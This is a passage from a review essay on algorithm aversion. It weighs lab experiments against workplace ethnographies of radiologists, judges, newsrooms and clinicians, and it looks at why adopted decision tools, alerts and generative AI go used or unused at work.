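Algorithm aversion persists when participants are paid modest amounts, although economists often suspect that unpaid participants answer carelessly and that proper payment would make biases disappear. Participants in the 2015 studies could earn up to $10 in the laboratory or $1 online, on top of a fee for taking part, and many of them gave up money by rejecting the model.

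The second of those studies varied the payment rule. All 206 participants first saw both the model's forecasts and their own. One group then earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth, another earned $1 for each one within 20 percentiles, and a third received a bonus that shrank as their average error grew. The maximum was $10 under every rule. Aversion appeared in all three groups but was strongest under the 20-percentile rule. It was clearly stronger there than under the average-error rule (p = 0.003), but the difference from the five-percentile rule was borderline (p = 0.059).

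Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own forecasts accounted for the rule's effect on choice. People rated this confidence at 3.2 out of 5 under the lenient rule, compared with 2.7 under the other two, while their confidence in the model hardly changed. An easy target made them feel that they could manage without help.

Something similar could happen at work, where many decisions look successful whoever makes them. If borrowers repay nearly all loans, a loan officer who meets her target every month has little reason to think software would do better. This extrapolates from students forecasting grades, but it suggests that the standard an organisation uses to judge its staff may matter as much as the size of the reward.

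It is still unclear how the amount of money at stake affects people's use of the algorithm. Study 2 changed the payment rule but kept the maximum payment constant, and the sums in all these experiments were small. In the first admissions study, relying on their own forecasts cost participants an average of 40 cents over ten forecasts. Filiz and colleagues presume that paying €8 instead of €4 would make no notable difference, but they leave this for others to test. Larger sums might lead people to use the algorithm despite disliking it, or to concentrate harder and become more attached to their own answers.

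It's also unclear in which direction pay would affect the comparison with the workplace. Salaried professionals usually earn the same whether or not they accept a particular recommendation. If paying people for accuracy makes them use advice more, the lack of such pay at work would help explain why professionals use tools less. But measuring how much it explains would require an experiment that compares payment with no payment for the same advice, and none of the experiments here did that.

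### Students, online workers and professionals

Results differ little between students and online workers. The 2015 studies found the effect of seeing errors both in laboratory participants with an average age in the low twenties and in online workers about ten years older. In the photograph task, Logg and colleagues found the same gap of 0.15 between the two labels in a university pool with a median age of 21 as in their first sample, which had a median age of 28. Older people in the first sample gave the algorithm no less weight than younger people did.

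Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals in American national security, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 online workers. Everyone estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three business and political events, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.30 typical of experiments on advice.

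Ignoring the algorithm seemed to make the professionals' forecasts less accurate, as Logg and colleagues conclude. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the online workers did better with advice from an algorithm.

The conclusion rests on three events, and the advice about them varied in accuracy. The team scored forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the errors in the stated probabilities and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on sanctions, where it gave a 12% chance to an event that happened two days before the deadline. Anyone who adopted all three numbers would have averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering "50%" every time. Any advantage the online workers had on these questions is therefore weak evidence that experts generally lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms. A longer list of events,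 with advice that was good on average, would be a much better test.

The groups differed in more than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, and they were on average seven years older than the online workers. They competed for an iPad, while the online workers competed for $10. The professionals had moderate forecasting experience, averaging 3.7 when asked how often they made forecasts for their job, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day).

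Other studies, however, also suggest that people with more knowledge or experience of a task rely less on advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a decision rule and did worse. Logg and colleagues cite one in which practising attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts. According to Filiz and colleagues, a comparison of radiologists with emergency physicians reading chest X-rays suggests that aversion grows with experience of the task. In their own data, students chose the algorithm about as often for familiar tasks (driving, recipes and weather, 63%) as for the three less familiar services (59%). This is weak evidence against the other results, because being used to driving is different from having a professional reputation for it.

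Expertise probably reduces the use of advice from people as well as from algorithms. If a hospital replaced its software with a panel of outside consultants, its senior doctors might use the advice just as little.

### What still holds in 2026

All the experiments on aversion and appreciation described so far collected their data before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, including the study by Filiz and colleagues, which was published in 2023 but run in November 2020. Their effect sizes are best treated as historical, because the word "algorithm" may no longer mean the same thing to participants. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define it, the most common answer, given by 42%, was mathematics, an equation or a calculation. A participant today may think of a chatbot that made a mistake when she used it that morning. She would then resemble the practised participants of 2015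 before the experiment began, whatever the researcher had planned.

Newer pooled results look less favourable to algorithms. In the 2019 experiments, labelling advice as algorithmic mostly had an effect of between 0.3 and 0.45 standard deviations in the algorithm's favour, while the consumer meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* found a small average aversion. These results don't necessarily show that opinion has changed, because the meta-analysis covers consumers' responses to many kinds of AI, while the 2019 experiments measured how far people moved their estimates towards a number they were given as advice.

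The 2015 data fit quite well with the proposal in *Psychological Bulletin* that people turn away from AI where they want personal treatment. Participants thought that people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but they saw no such advantage in ranking states, where seeing errors also had a weaker effect. The matchmaking experiment fits less well, because predicting attraction sounds like a very personal task. Perhaps it matters whether people want personal treatment for themselves, since these participants were judging strangers.

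People still accept plenty of advice from AI, as participants did in Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. But an acceptance rate alone can't show appreciation or aversion, since people might have treated a human adviser the same way.

Advice from language models is even harder to study with the older designs, which keep a number the same and change only the label saying who or what produced it. A language model gives reasons, answers objections and may adjust its answers to the user's view, and a human adviser who did all this would differ from the model in more than the label. An experimenter can put a human name on a finished paragraph of advice, but that leaves out the conversation, which may be what persuades people. People will probably still use advice less when the alternative is their own judgment, and visible errors will probably still tend to put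 them off, but there is much less reason to expect these effects to be the same size as in the older experiments.

### How much of the gap could these features close?

Of the three features, the evidence of an effect is strongest for the choice of participants. Replacing online workers with professionals might lower the average weight on an algorithm's advice from around 0.4 to below 0.3. Grave stakes might also lower use, perhaps by as much as the 20 percentage points in Filiz's data, but that figure comes from imagined consequences and a choice between two outside providers. Pay could raise or lower use. Adding these effects together would be a mistake, because they come from different measures and may overlap. For example, professionals may discount advice partly because their decisions are grave.

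Even after a generous allowance, people still make some use of the advice, whereas many of the breast radiologists seem to have made almost none. The remaining gap is smaller if the workplace evidence consists of overrides, because people can override advice that they have partly used. The loan officer put an applicant's chance of default at 10%, while the software's estimate was 24%. She would have needed to give the software's estimate a weight above 0.71 to cross her 20% limit and refuse the loan. The bank would record an override whether her weight was 0.45 or 0.2.

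The word "aversion" may also be wrong for what happens at work. Filiz and colleagues collected 24 published definitions of algorithm aversion and argue that the term should apply only when people reject an algorithm they know is better. Their students knew this because the instructions stated the odds, but the breast radiologists had no such assurance about their tool. Under the strict definition, a doctor who disregards a tool is not averse to algorithms if she has no reason to think it performs better than she does.

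The strongest reason to look beyond stakes, pay and participants is that the lung radiologists at that hospital did use their AI tool, unlike the breast radiologists. Both groups were trained specialists with the same employer, and both made decisions that a patient's life could depend on. Features that the two departments largely shared can't explain why only one used its tool.

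## What do ethnographers see at work, and what can their method establish?

An experiment would record how the breast and lung radiologists differed in using their tools as two averages. Lebovitz and colleagues watched what people did in the minutes after a disagreement appeared on the screen. Their observations are better evidence than averages of how people come to use or drop advice, but worse evidence of how often they do.

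### Three departments, three tools

From January 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues followed 40 radiologists in the hospital's chest, breast and paediatric imaging departments. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses, held 33 interviews (21 of them informal, during work or short breaks) and read the regulatory filings and published research on the tools. They also watched cases without AI, for example when the software was down, so they knew how the radiologists worked unaided. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud because they were teaching students and trainees.

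The chest radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes cancer. The breast radiologists searched mammograms for abnormalities and judged whether they were dangerous. The paediatric radiologists estimated "bone age", the maturity of a child's skeleton, by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. Doctors use the result when deciding whether to give a child growth hormone.

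All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. In each department, the radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the tool's output, which differed from their opinion in most of the observed cases.

### What the radiologists did about disagreement

The lung radiologists investigated each area the tool had circled by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and looking at earlier scans. One found three circles on areas he had not flagged himself. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. When the tool failed to load for another patient, his colleague messaged the technician, then telephoned, and worked on a different case while she waited. Eventually she reluctantly wrote the report without the tool.

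Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation practices". It took extra time, although the lung radiologists were also under pressure to work quickly.

The breast radiologists only glanced at the tool's marks, and they also disregarded the tool when it didn't mark an area that worried them. One explained that you couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the software hadn't marked anything.

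The paediatric radiologists had looked forward to their tool because matching pictures seemed an ideal job for a computer. But it gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", while they were trained to work in whole years. One radiologist judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, but the tool's estimate was close to 10. She rechecked the X-ray and the textbook, saw nothing new and kept her answer.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why checking became routine in only one department: how much the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other material they could check it against. A CT scan offers many ways to examine a suspicious spot, whereas a single X-ray of a hand offers few. All three reasons are plausible, but the three departments differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which reasons matter. "Interrogation" also describes what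 the lung radiologists did more than it explains it. Looking closely at the tool's marks is part of taking them seriously, so it can't fully explain why the radiologists took them seriously.

### Is there evidence of unthinking acceptance?

Lebovitz and colleagues also write that radiologists in the breast and paediatric departments either ignored the tool or accepted its output without much reflection. They argue that such use is close to automation, even though a doctor signs the report. If so, ethnographers find over-reliance as well as resistance, and the usual picture of stubborn professionals is incomplete. But in the cases they describe in detail from these two departments, the radiologists ignored the tool.

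*Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper on the same fieldwork, provides somewhat better evidence. It reports that the paediatric radiologists corrected the tool's bone age in over 68% of cases, by between one month and two and a half years. In the remaining cases, they left the figure that the software had already entered in their report. Sometimes they did so because they agreed with it. One radiologist arrived at 12 years, saw "12 years 2 months" and thought that close enough. But the record would look the same if a tired doctor had just left the figure as it was.

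The corrections are ambiguous too. One radiologist said she sometimes adjusted her estimate towards the tool's. If her first estimate was 8, the tool's was 10 and she wrote 9, the hospital's records would show a correction, but her weight of advice would be 0.5.

A few radiologists changed how they made their own estimates. One, who had just dictated "13 years and 4 months", said, "I guess I've been doing that since the AI started doing it." The tool had affected the form of her judgment in every case, even when she disagreed with it. Researchers could not detect this from an override rate or a weight of advice, and an experiment lasting a few minutes would probably end before it happened.

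### Two accounts of the lung department

The 2019 and 2022 papers disagree about how much the detection tool influenced lung radiologists. In the 2019 paper, both lung and breast radiologists paused briefly over the tool's marks but rarely made a meaningful change to a diagnosis. In the 2022 paper, lung radiologists regularly updated their opinions after examining the marks. The 2019 paper also describes some senior radiologists as using the tools less consistently than trainees did, whereas the 2022 paper describes senior and junior radiologists as using them similarly. One senior breast radiologist in the 2019 paper admitted to skipping the tool when in a rush.

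Some of this may come from differences in the data. The earlier paper draws on 34 radiologists, including eight residents (doctors still in specialist training), and on just over 500 diagnoses, about a third of which involved AI. The later one has roughly twice as many diagnoses and includes only licensed doctors and senior fellows. The definition of a change may also differ between the two papers. Nearly everyone has some lung nodules, as one radiologist told students, and most are harmless. A radiologist who adds two small nodules to a report has used the tool, but may not have changed her view of whether the patient has cancer.

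A count of changed reports in each department would have helped to settle the matter, but neither paper gives one. The contrast between the departments is therefore less certain than the 2022 paper makes it seem. Both papers support the weaker claim that the breast radiologists had a particularly low opinion of their tool while several lung radiologists valued theirs, but it is unknown how often that difference in attitude changed a diagnosis.

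### What observation can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The radiologist who rejected one circle and accepted two shows that a busy specialist can use unexplained advice selectively, by checking it against his own evidence. Even if he was unusual, his case disproves the claim that doctors never use advice they can't explain.

A mechanism observed in one workplace gains support when studies of other workplaces find it too. For *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) studied radiologists in hospitals and cancer screening centres over 18 months in 2019 and 2020. They found that radiologists used what they knew about the patient to help decide whether a visible anomaly was a disease. The detection tools did not process this information. The radiologists in the American hospital similarly consulted a patient's medical history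 and earlier images before judging a suspicious area. Disagreement between a radiologist and a tool may therefore come from different information as well as from different interpretations of the same image.

Observation also shows how people use a tool. This often meant one click and a glance in the breast department, but could mean several minutes of further examination in the lung department. Sometimes the tool just brought relief. One lung radiologist said she felt "very comfortable" reporting a clear scan when neither she nor the tool had found a nodule. Such reassurance is a large part of the purpose of a second opinion, but neither a weight of advice nor an override record would capture it.

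Experiments also tend to leave out what people do before and after they receive advice. At work, someone has to notice that the software has failed, decide whether to wait for it, find other evidence to compare with its output and sign a report under her own name. In a judge-advisor experiment, participants simply receive the advice and usually have nothing to check it against.

Ethnographers also study how these tools are built. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of developers who were building a machine-learning system to help a large international organisation select job candidates. The developers set out to exclude the hiring experts from the process because they believed data would reveal the truth better than experts could. They ended up alternating between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it.

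This case complicates most experiments, in which participants who see a number labelled "algorithm" are supposed to weigh an algorithm's output against human judgment. If recruiters have helped to shape a hiring system, its recommendations already contain some of their judgment, and a recruiter who follows them may partly be agreeing with her colleagues. However, the study is about how the system was made, so it does not show how often recruiters follow its recommendations.

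### What observation leaves open

An ethnography of one site can't show how common a pattern is. Lebovitz and colleagues found that habits differed among three departments of a single hospital, so another hospital could easily differ from all three. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) covers the use of Copilot, a generative AI assistant, at large firms that were keen to adopt it early. Workers who received the tool used it in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. An accurate ethnography of either firm could therefore mislead a manager at the other.

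Observers also seldom know what a person would have decided without the tool. The hospital was a better place than most to learn this, because radiologists formed an opinion before consulting the software, as participants do in a judge-advisor experiment. But that opinion may have differed from the one they would have reached in a hospital with no AI. A radiologist who expects a second check might search less carefully, or more carefully if she dislikes being corrected. One lung radiologist doubted that any of her colleagues looked less closely because they had AI, but an observer who saw only this hospital could not test that.

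It is even harder to establish whether the radiologists were wrong to ignore a tool. In one case, a breast radiologist had called a patient back for further images because of an area that the tool had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at the new images and recorded the area as benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient the extra appointment. But nobody knew her long-term health, so the second judgment was also an opinion. Lebovitz and colleagues add that the "correct" answers used to judge AI tools often rest on expert opinion too, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

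In published tests, the bone-age tool matched paediatric radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. In the hospital, its age estimate differed from the radiologist's in about two thirds of cases. Both figures could be right, because the range of normal bone ages is wide. One radiologist put the standard deviation at 28 months, so two estimates a year apart will often lead to the same verdict. Many of the disagreements that frustrated the radiologists may not have affected the children's treatment.

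### Do people know how much advice influences them?

The most serious objection to qualitative evidence is that people may not know how much a tool affects them. If judges sincerely believe they ignore a risk score, but their decisions shift towards it because they have seen it, a researcher who relies on their account will wrongly report that they resist it.

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) recruited eight sitting judges in two American states whose courts use the Public Safety Assessment. This instrument scores a defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest before trial. A table then converts the scores into a recommendation, ranging from simple release to strict conditions or detention. The judges thought aloud on video calls of about an hour while deciding an average of 4.4 invented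 cases, modelled on real ones from Iowa.

After deciding each case, the judges saw "counterfactual explanations", which describe how the recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different. For example, one fewer missed court date might lead to a milder recommendation. These explanations were meant to show how sensitive the instrument is to small changes, but the judges mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones and revised their decisions to fit them. Once they understood the mistake, they set the explanations aside, because nothing about the defendant had changed. More thorough training for the last four judges made no difference. Only one judge described a use for the explanations, saying that a big jump in the recommendation after a small change would cast doubt on the instrument.

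A record of decisions would have shown some of these revisions but not the misunderstanding behind them. Hearing people reason aloud can reveal a mechanism even outside the workplace, as long as the participants do the job being studied.

The judges' accounts of the instrument were less consistent. Several said they concentrated on the charge and the defendant's record. One said of the recommendations, "I never look at these, honestly, when I'm making decisions in court." But a judge who claimed to rely mostly on the facts of the case also described accepting the recommendation when the instrument rated the risk very low or very high. Another tended to follow the recommendation, for consistency, when it was close to their own view. A third believed that judges had been asked to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the instrument. One of the researchers, who had attended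 the judges' training, remembered a weaker message, that judges kept full discretion but that an evaluation would be impossible if they never followed the recommendations.

These interviews show that a general statement such as "I focus on the case" can hide a good deal of deference, but they don't show that judges underestimate the instrument's influence. The judges saw the recommendation along with the facts of each case, so they made no earlier, unaided decision to compare with their final one. Yacoby and colleagues base the claim about underestimation on experiments by Green and Chen, mostly with lay people. They also suggest, plausibly, that judges may play down the instrument's influence to protect their autonomy and status. The objection is therefore credible for judges but unproven.

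### How far does direct observation help?

Ethnographers can reply that watching people is different from asking them. In the paediatric department, a survey taken before the tool arrived would have found enthusiastic radiologists who considered assessing bone age an easy task and expected software to save them time. The observer, who did not have to rely on the radiologists' memories, saw them correct most of the tool's answers and take longer over each case.

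The reply works better for behaviour that others can see, such as skipping the tool, zooming in on a mark or rewriting a report, than for influence that people don't notice. Lebovitz and colleagues learned a radiologist's first opinion largely from what she said aloud, so their observations depended partly on self-report. In the paediatric department, the tool's figure was already in the report on a side monitor when the radiologist opened the case. She may have glanced at it before she finished her own estimate, and neither she nor the observer would necessarily have known.

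An observer's presence could also change behaviour. A radiologist might examine the tool's marks more carefully with a researcher beside her, or voice more scepticism than she feels. Ten months is long enough for people to get used to a visitor, which probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Not every study described as ethnographic relies mainly on observation. At least ten of the participants in the study by Anichini and colleagues gave interviews without being observed at work, so their evidence is as open to the objection as the judges'.

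Yacoby and colleagues recommend checking both interviews and ethnographies against data on decisions. The bone-age task would suit such a check, because the hospital could hide the tool's figure in a random half of cases and compare the final reports. If the final estimates were closer to the tool's figures when the radiologists could see them, the tool would be influencing the radiologists, regardless of what they said or how many figures they corrected.

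### Which workplaces, and which tools?

The organisations that agree to let ethnographers in may be unusual. This hospital was well funded, with highly expert staff and strict professional accountability. Lebovitz and colleagues suspect that unthinking use of algorithmic advice would be more common in hospitals with fewer resources and lower standards. If they are right, ethnographies of elite institutions overstate how much workers resist such advice. But doctors at a poorer hospital might also have less time for the checks that made the lung tool useful, and might respond by ignoring their tool altogether. The study can't establish which would happen.

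Recent studies of generative AI sometimes select participants in the opposite direction. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) interviewed people in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses who had used such tools for work at least three times a week over the previous six months, and some of them also showed how they used the tools. This selection suits a study of how people cope with a tool's faults, but it excludes anyone who tried the tool and gave up. Comparing this group with the breast radiologists would make generative AI look far more welcome than older tools, partly because the radiologists were included in their study whether or not they liked the software.

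The hospital evidence is also limited by its age. The fieldwork took place in 2019, and the breast and chest departments had bought their tools several years earlier. The vendors had updated the software, but Lebovitz reports that opinions of it became fixed early, so some radiologists may have been judging the tool by mistakes made by an older version. None of the three tools could explain its output or answer a question, so the radiologists' complaints about missing reasons may not apply to software that gives them. Doctors would still need time and independent evidence to check those reasons, so the findings about those needs depend less on the technology.

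Generative AI is also harder to observe. The radiologists used an official tool on a large screen in a shared room, and regulations prevented it from learning on the job. By contrast, according to *Configuration Work* (2025), much use of language models at work happens without approval, so workers may hide it or play it down, and the models keep changing during the research. The title of a 2026 interview study, *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, suggests the same difficulty. An observer across the desk could easily miss a worker pasting a question into a chatbot on her phone.

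*Configuration Work* responds by making workers partners in the research. In a studio, they annotate their own conversation histories, give the same prompts to different models, and draw how they pursued a particular goal. The exercises deliberately disrupt ordinary work to make the AI's role easier to see. Conversation histories are more reliable evidence than memory because they record what the worker asked and what the model answered. But workers have to be willing to share them, and those with the most to hide are probably the least likely to do so.

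## Why do tools that an organisation has adopted go unused?

The breast radiologists clicked to display their tool's marks, but in some workplaces staff never open a tool that managers have installed on every computer. The organisation may want the tool mainly for show, or staff may be protecting their own way of working. The advice may also come at a bad moment or take too long to check. Leaving a tool unopened may therefore have little to do with how people weigh advice.

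### Adopting a tool for appearances

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many programmes and procedures that barely affect daily work. The standard theory held that formal structures exist because they coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan added that they also exist because people come to see certain professions, programmes and technologies as the proper way to do things. An organisation that has them looks competent to funders, courts and the public, whether or not they help. They write that using an accepted technology "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

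General rules often fit particular cases badly. For example, a conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient. An organisation that enforced such rules strictly would do worse work, and one that inspected its results closely would create a record of its failures. But if it openly dropped the rules, it would lose support. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore keep the formal structure, leave the work to professionals and avoid checking whether the two match. They call this decoupling. Their examples include hospitals that try to ignore data on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

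On this theory, a court might buy a risk assessment instrument to show that it takes fairness seriously, but never check whether judges read the scores. Decoupling should be most common where outsiders can't easily judge the results, as in courts and schools, and less common in a factory whose customers can inspect the product. Organisations in the same field should also own similar tools but use them very differently.

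Meyer and Rowan illustrate their argument with examples but don't test it. An unused tool is weak evidence for it, because people also don't use tools that are slow or inaccurate. Better evidence would be that managers benefited from having the tool and took little interest in whether anyone used it.

### Newsrooms and criminal courts

In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin describes the gap between the intended and actual effects of algorithms as decoupling. She observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, according to a Stanford news report, and then gathered information on three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. She also interviewed reporters, editors, judges, defence attorneys and probation officers.

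The newsrooms had software such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people visit each article and how long they stay. Editorial managers had it installed on every computer and encouraged writers to follow their numbers. Some writers never looked, and some avoided the software on principle. One found the figures "kind of stressful". In the courts, many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores available to them, and many staff doubted the reliability of tools made by private companies. (Chartbeat measures an audience and doesn't recommend a decision, so the courts are the closer example of algorithmic advice.)

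Christin found that managers and executives often described their organisations as modern and data-driven, which fits Meyer and Rowan's account of why organisations adopt such tools. But the newsroom managers did want writers to look at the numbers, so some of the gap between adoption and use came from the staff. They limited the software's effect on their work through foot-dragging, gaming and open critique, which Christin calls buffering strategies.

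The three strategies would look different in an organisation's records. Foot-dragging, or putting off using the tool, should show up as low use in a log. Gaming may look like compliance. For example, a probation officer who wants a lenient score for a defendant might pick the mildest defensible answer to each question on the form. If the judge follows the score, the court will record reliance on the algorithm, although the officer's judgment shaped the result. Open critique may appear only in interviews, since people can complain about a tool and still use it.

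Brayne and Christin found that police and legal professionals resisted predictive algorithms by foot-dragging and obscuring data. The professionals feared losing their skills and coming under closer surveillance by managers. Brayne and Christin conclude that the algorithms move people's discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it. A researcher who examines only the final decision could miss that discretion.

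### When pretending to use a tool leads to real change

Decoupling does not always last. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) is a two-year field study of a telecoms company's sales department as it introduced an algorithmic tool. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), the company's 100 account managers knew their business customers through frequent lunches and sporting events, and kept track of their family lives. Data scientists with no experience of selling wanted to identify customers' needs from historical data instead.

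The account managers claimed to use the new tool but mostly carried on as before. The data scientists knew that use was limited but hid this from management and declared the project a success. Management then introduced the technology fully, and the company eventually made the account managers redundant.

In this company, pretending to comply helped to destroy the old habits that it usually seems to protect, because it hid evidence that might have made management hesitate to cut the jobs. A single case can't rule out that the company would have cut them anyway, but the researchers report that management made the change without real evidence that the new methods worked better. Whether an ethnographer described an unused tool or a department transformed by it would have depended on when they observed the company.

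### Advice at the wrong moment

Some tools go unused because their advice doesn't fit the order in which people work, without anyone resisting them or pretending to use them. Several of the professionals Yu and colleagues interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* named poor fit with existing workflows as a barrier. Hospital software provides good examples because it records how clinicians respond to each alert.

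*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of them and had to choose a reason from a list. In 88% of the overrides, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Many may have agreed with the advice and followed it later, but their responses were still recorded as overrides. But the published list of reasons has no option for simply disagreeing, so clinicians who thought the advice was wrong may have chosen the closest option. Some did express disagreement in written comments.

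An alert can also appear before anyone is able to act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check the medicines that a new hospital patient takes at home. Pharmacists and doctors share this job, and if a doctor opens the record before the pharmacist has finished, the reminder appears even though the doctor can do nothing useful except close it.

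Advice may also go unused because it comes after a treatment has begun. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%. The published counts imply that they accepted 96% when the patient had not taken such a painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had. Some of these overrides were probably sensible, since a doctor has reason to continue a drug that the patient has already taken without trouble.

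### How frequent alerts come to be dismissed

Even well-timed advice adds to workload, because it takes time to check. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, describes a hospital whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which the hospital later judged clinically insignificant. Assuming each alert took 30 seconds to check, staff would spend 24 minutes per admission to find about four that mattered. That is six minutes for each useful alert, while the breast radiologists had under three minutes for an entire case.

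Override rates are also high for warnings that two drugs may interact. The same review gives a range of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts, and notes that rates have stayed high for 20 years.

Repeated false alarms seem to turn dismissing an alert from a decision into a habit. At first, a doctor reads each warning and finds that nearly all are irrelevant. She then begins to skim them, and eventually closes them without reading. Ignoring alerts may be a reasonable policy when so few matter, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who override by habit will also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

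It is harder to say whether the number of alerts or their poor quality does more damage. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported less vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the study surveyed nurses only once and relied partly on their own reports, and wards with more alerts may differ in other ways. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission later cut the number by 75% and found that staff accepted the system better, but it did this by making the alerts more selective, so their number and quality changed together.

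Override rates are sometimes low. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* analysed 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia and found that doctors overrode 22% in the emergency room and 29% in outpatient care. In the painkiller study, emergency clinicians accepted 72 of 75 warnings, while those in family and internal medicine accepted only 48%. If pressure alone caused neglect, emergency departments should have had the highest override rates. Perhaps it matters more whether doctors are starting a treatment, as emergency doctors often are, or continuing one, as family doctors often are.

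Overriding an alert can be appropriate. HealthExec reported that Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts of several kinds and found that clinicians had overridden about half. The researchers classified about half of those overrides as appropriate.

### When a heavy workload makes people follow advice

In the laboratory, time pressure can increase reliance on algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) had participants recommend jokes to simulated customers. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants. For each customer, a participant saw ratings of four jokes and then chose, from eight others, one the customer might like. The session had five five-minute rounds.

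Under high load, a new customer joined the queue every eight seconds on average. Participants earned more for serving customers quickly and for choosing jokes that customers rated highly. The instructions published by Snyder and colleagues show that the algorithm's suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button. Clicking it also selected the suggested joke, which the participant could then submit or replace with another. Consultation was therefore voluntary, unlike in a standard judge-advisor experiment.

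Participants used the advice more when the load was high and when the algorithm was better. Those with the better algorithm made better recommendations than those with no algorithm. But they worked faster only when the load was also high, although working faster would have earned them more in every condition. Deciding whether to follow the advice took time, which is part of why the algorithm did not speed up the other groups. In the group with the better algorithm and the high load, participants increasingly defaulted to the algorithm in later rounds.

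*Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm, even though using it improved their performance. It attributes the growing effect of load to experience, because participants who served more customers had more chances to learn how good the advice was.

The joke experiment and the hospital records are compatible if people under pressure tend to choose the quickest acceptable way to finish. In the experiment, the quickest way was to click the algorithm's button instead of comparing ratings. A doctor who sees a drug warning has already chosen a prescription, so the quickest option is to close the warning. Heavy workloads should therefore make people more likely to follow advice that completes their task and to ignore advice that adds to it. Past experience should strengthen either tendency. The participants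 saw their earnings after each customer and could learn that the better algorithm helped them, whereas many doctors have learned that most warnings are irrelevant.

Some of the radiologists don't fit this explanation. The paediatric radiologists could have left the bone-age tool's figure in the report but usually corrected it, and the lung radiologists checked their tool's marks despite being busy. Specialists who sign a report under their own name evidently don't always choose the easier option. Testing the explanation would require an experiment that varies both the workload and whether accepting or ignoring the same advice takes more effort. Snyder and colleagues varied the workload and the quality of the algorithm, but not which response took more effort.

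### What professionals say about their choices

Yu and colleagues grouped their interviewees' reasons for using or avoiding AI into four factors: the professional's background, their view of the model, the consequences for them (including workload and legal liability), and the effects they expect on others, such as patients or employers.

The team used these factors to compare how different professions treat similar tools. Interviewees in journalism, law and the public sector described using AI to search and sort large collections of documents. Those in medicine said doctors seldom did so, although they spend much of their time reviewing patients' histories. Saving time was evidently not a sufficient reason for doctors to use the tools. The medical interviewees trusted their own expertise, doubted that the tools were safe or added much, and worried about malpractice claims.

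How easily a person can check the output also seems to matter. One public health interviewee asked AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula doesn't work when typed in. Checking a formula takes seconds, but a doctor who suspects that a summary has left something out of a patient's history may have to read the whole history, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

Yu and colleagues' interviews are more useful for suggesting causes than for ranking them. Only two of the 16 interviewees came from law, and five were mainly researchers. People can also give respectable reasons for a choice they made out of habit. Still, interviewees in all four fields said attitudes improved with exposure to the models, especially where the organisation supported their use. They also spoke more warmly of chatbots than of tools that give a single recommendation, because they can ask a chatbot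 questions.

### Using AI without approval

Staff also use tools that their employer has not adopted. Vieira da Cunha and Carugati's *Systems of Transfiguration and the Adoption of IT under Surveillance* describes a 15-month ethnography of a sales unit that was introducing Siebel, a commercial software system. The staff organised their work in a system they had improvised and kept hidden from their managers, and they used Siebel to appear compliant.

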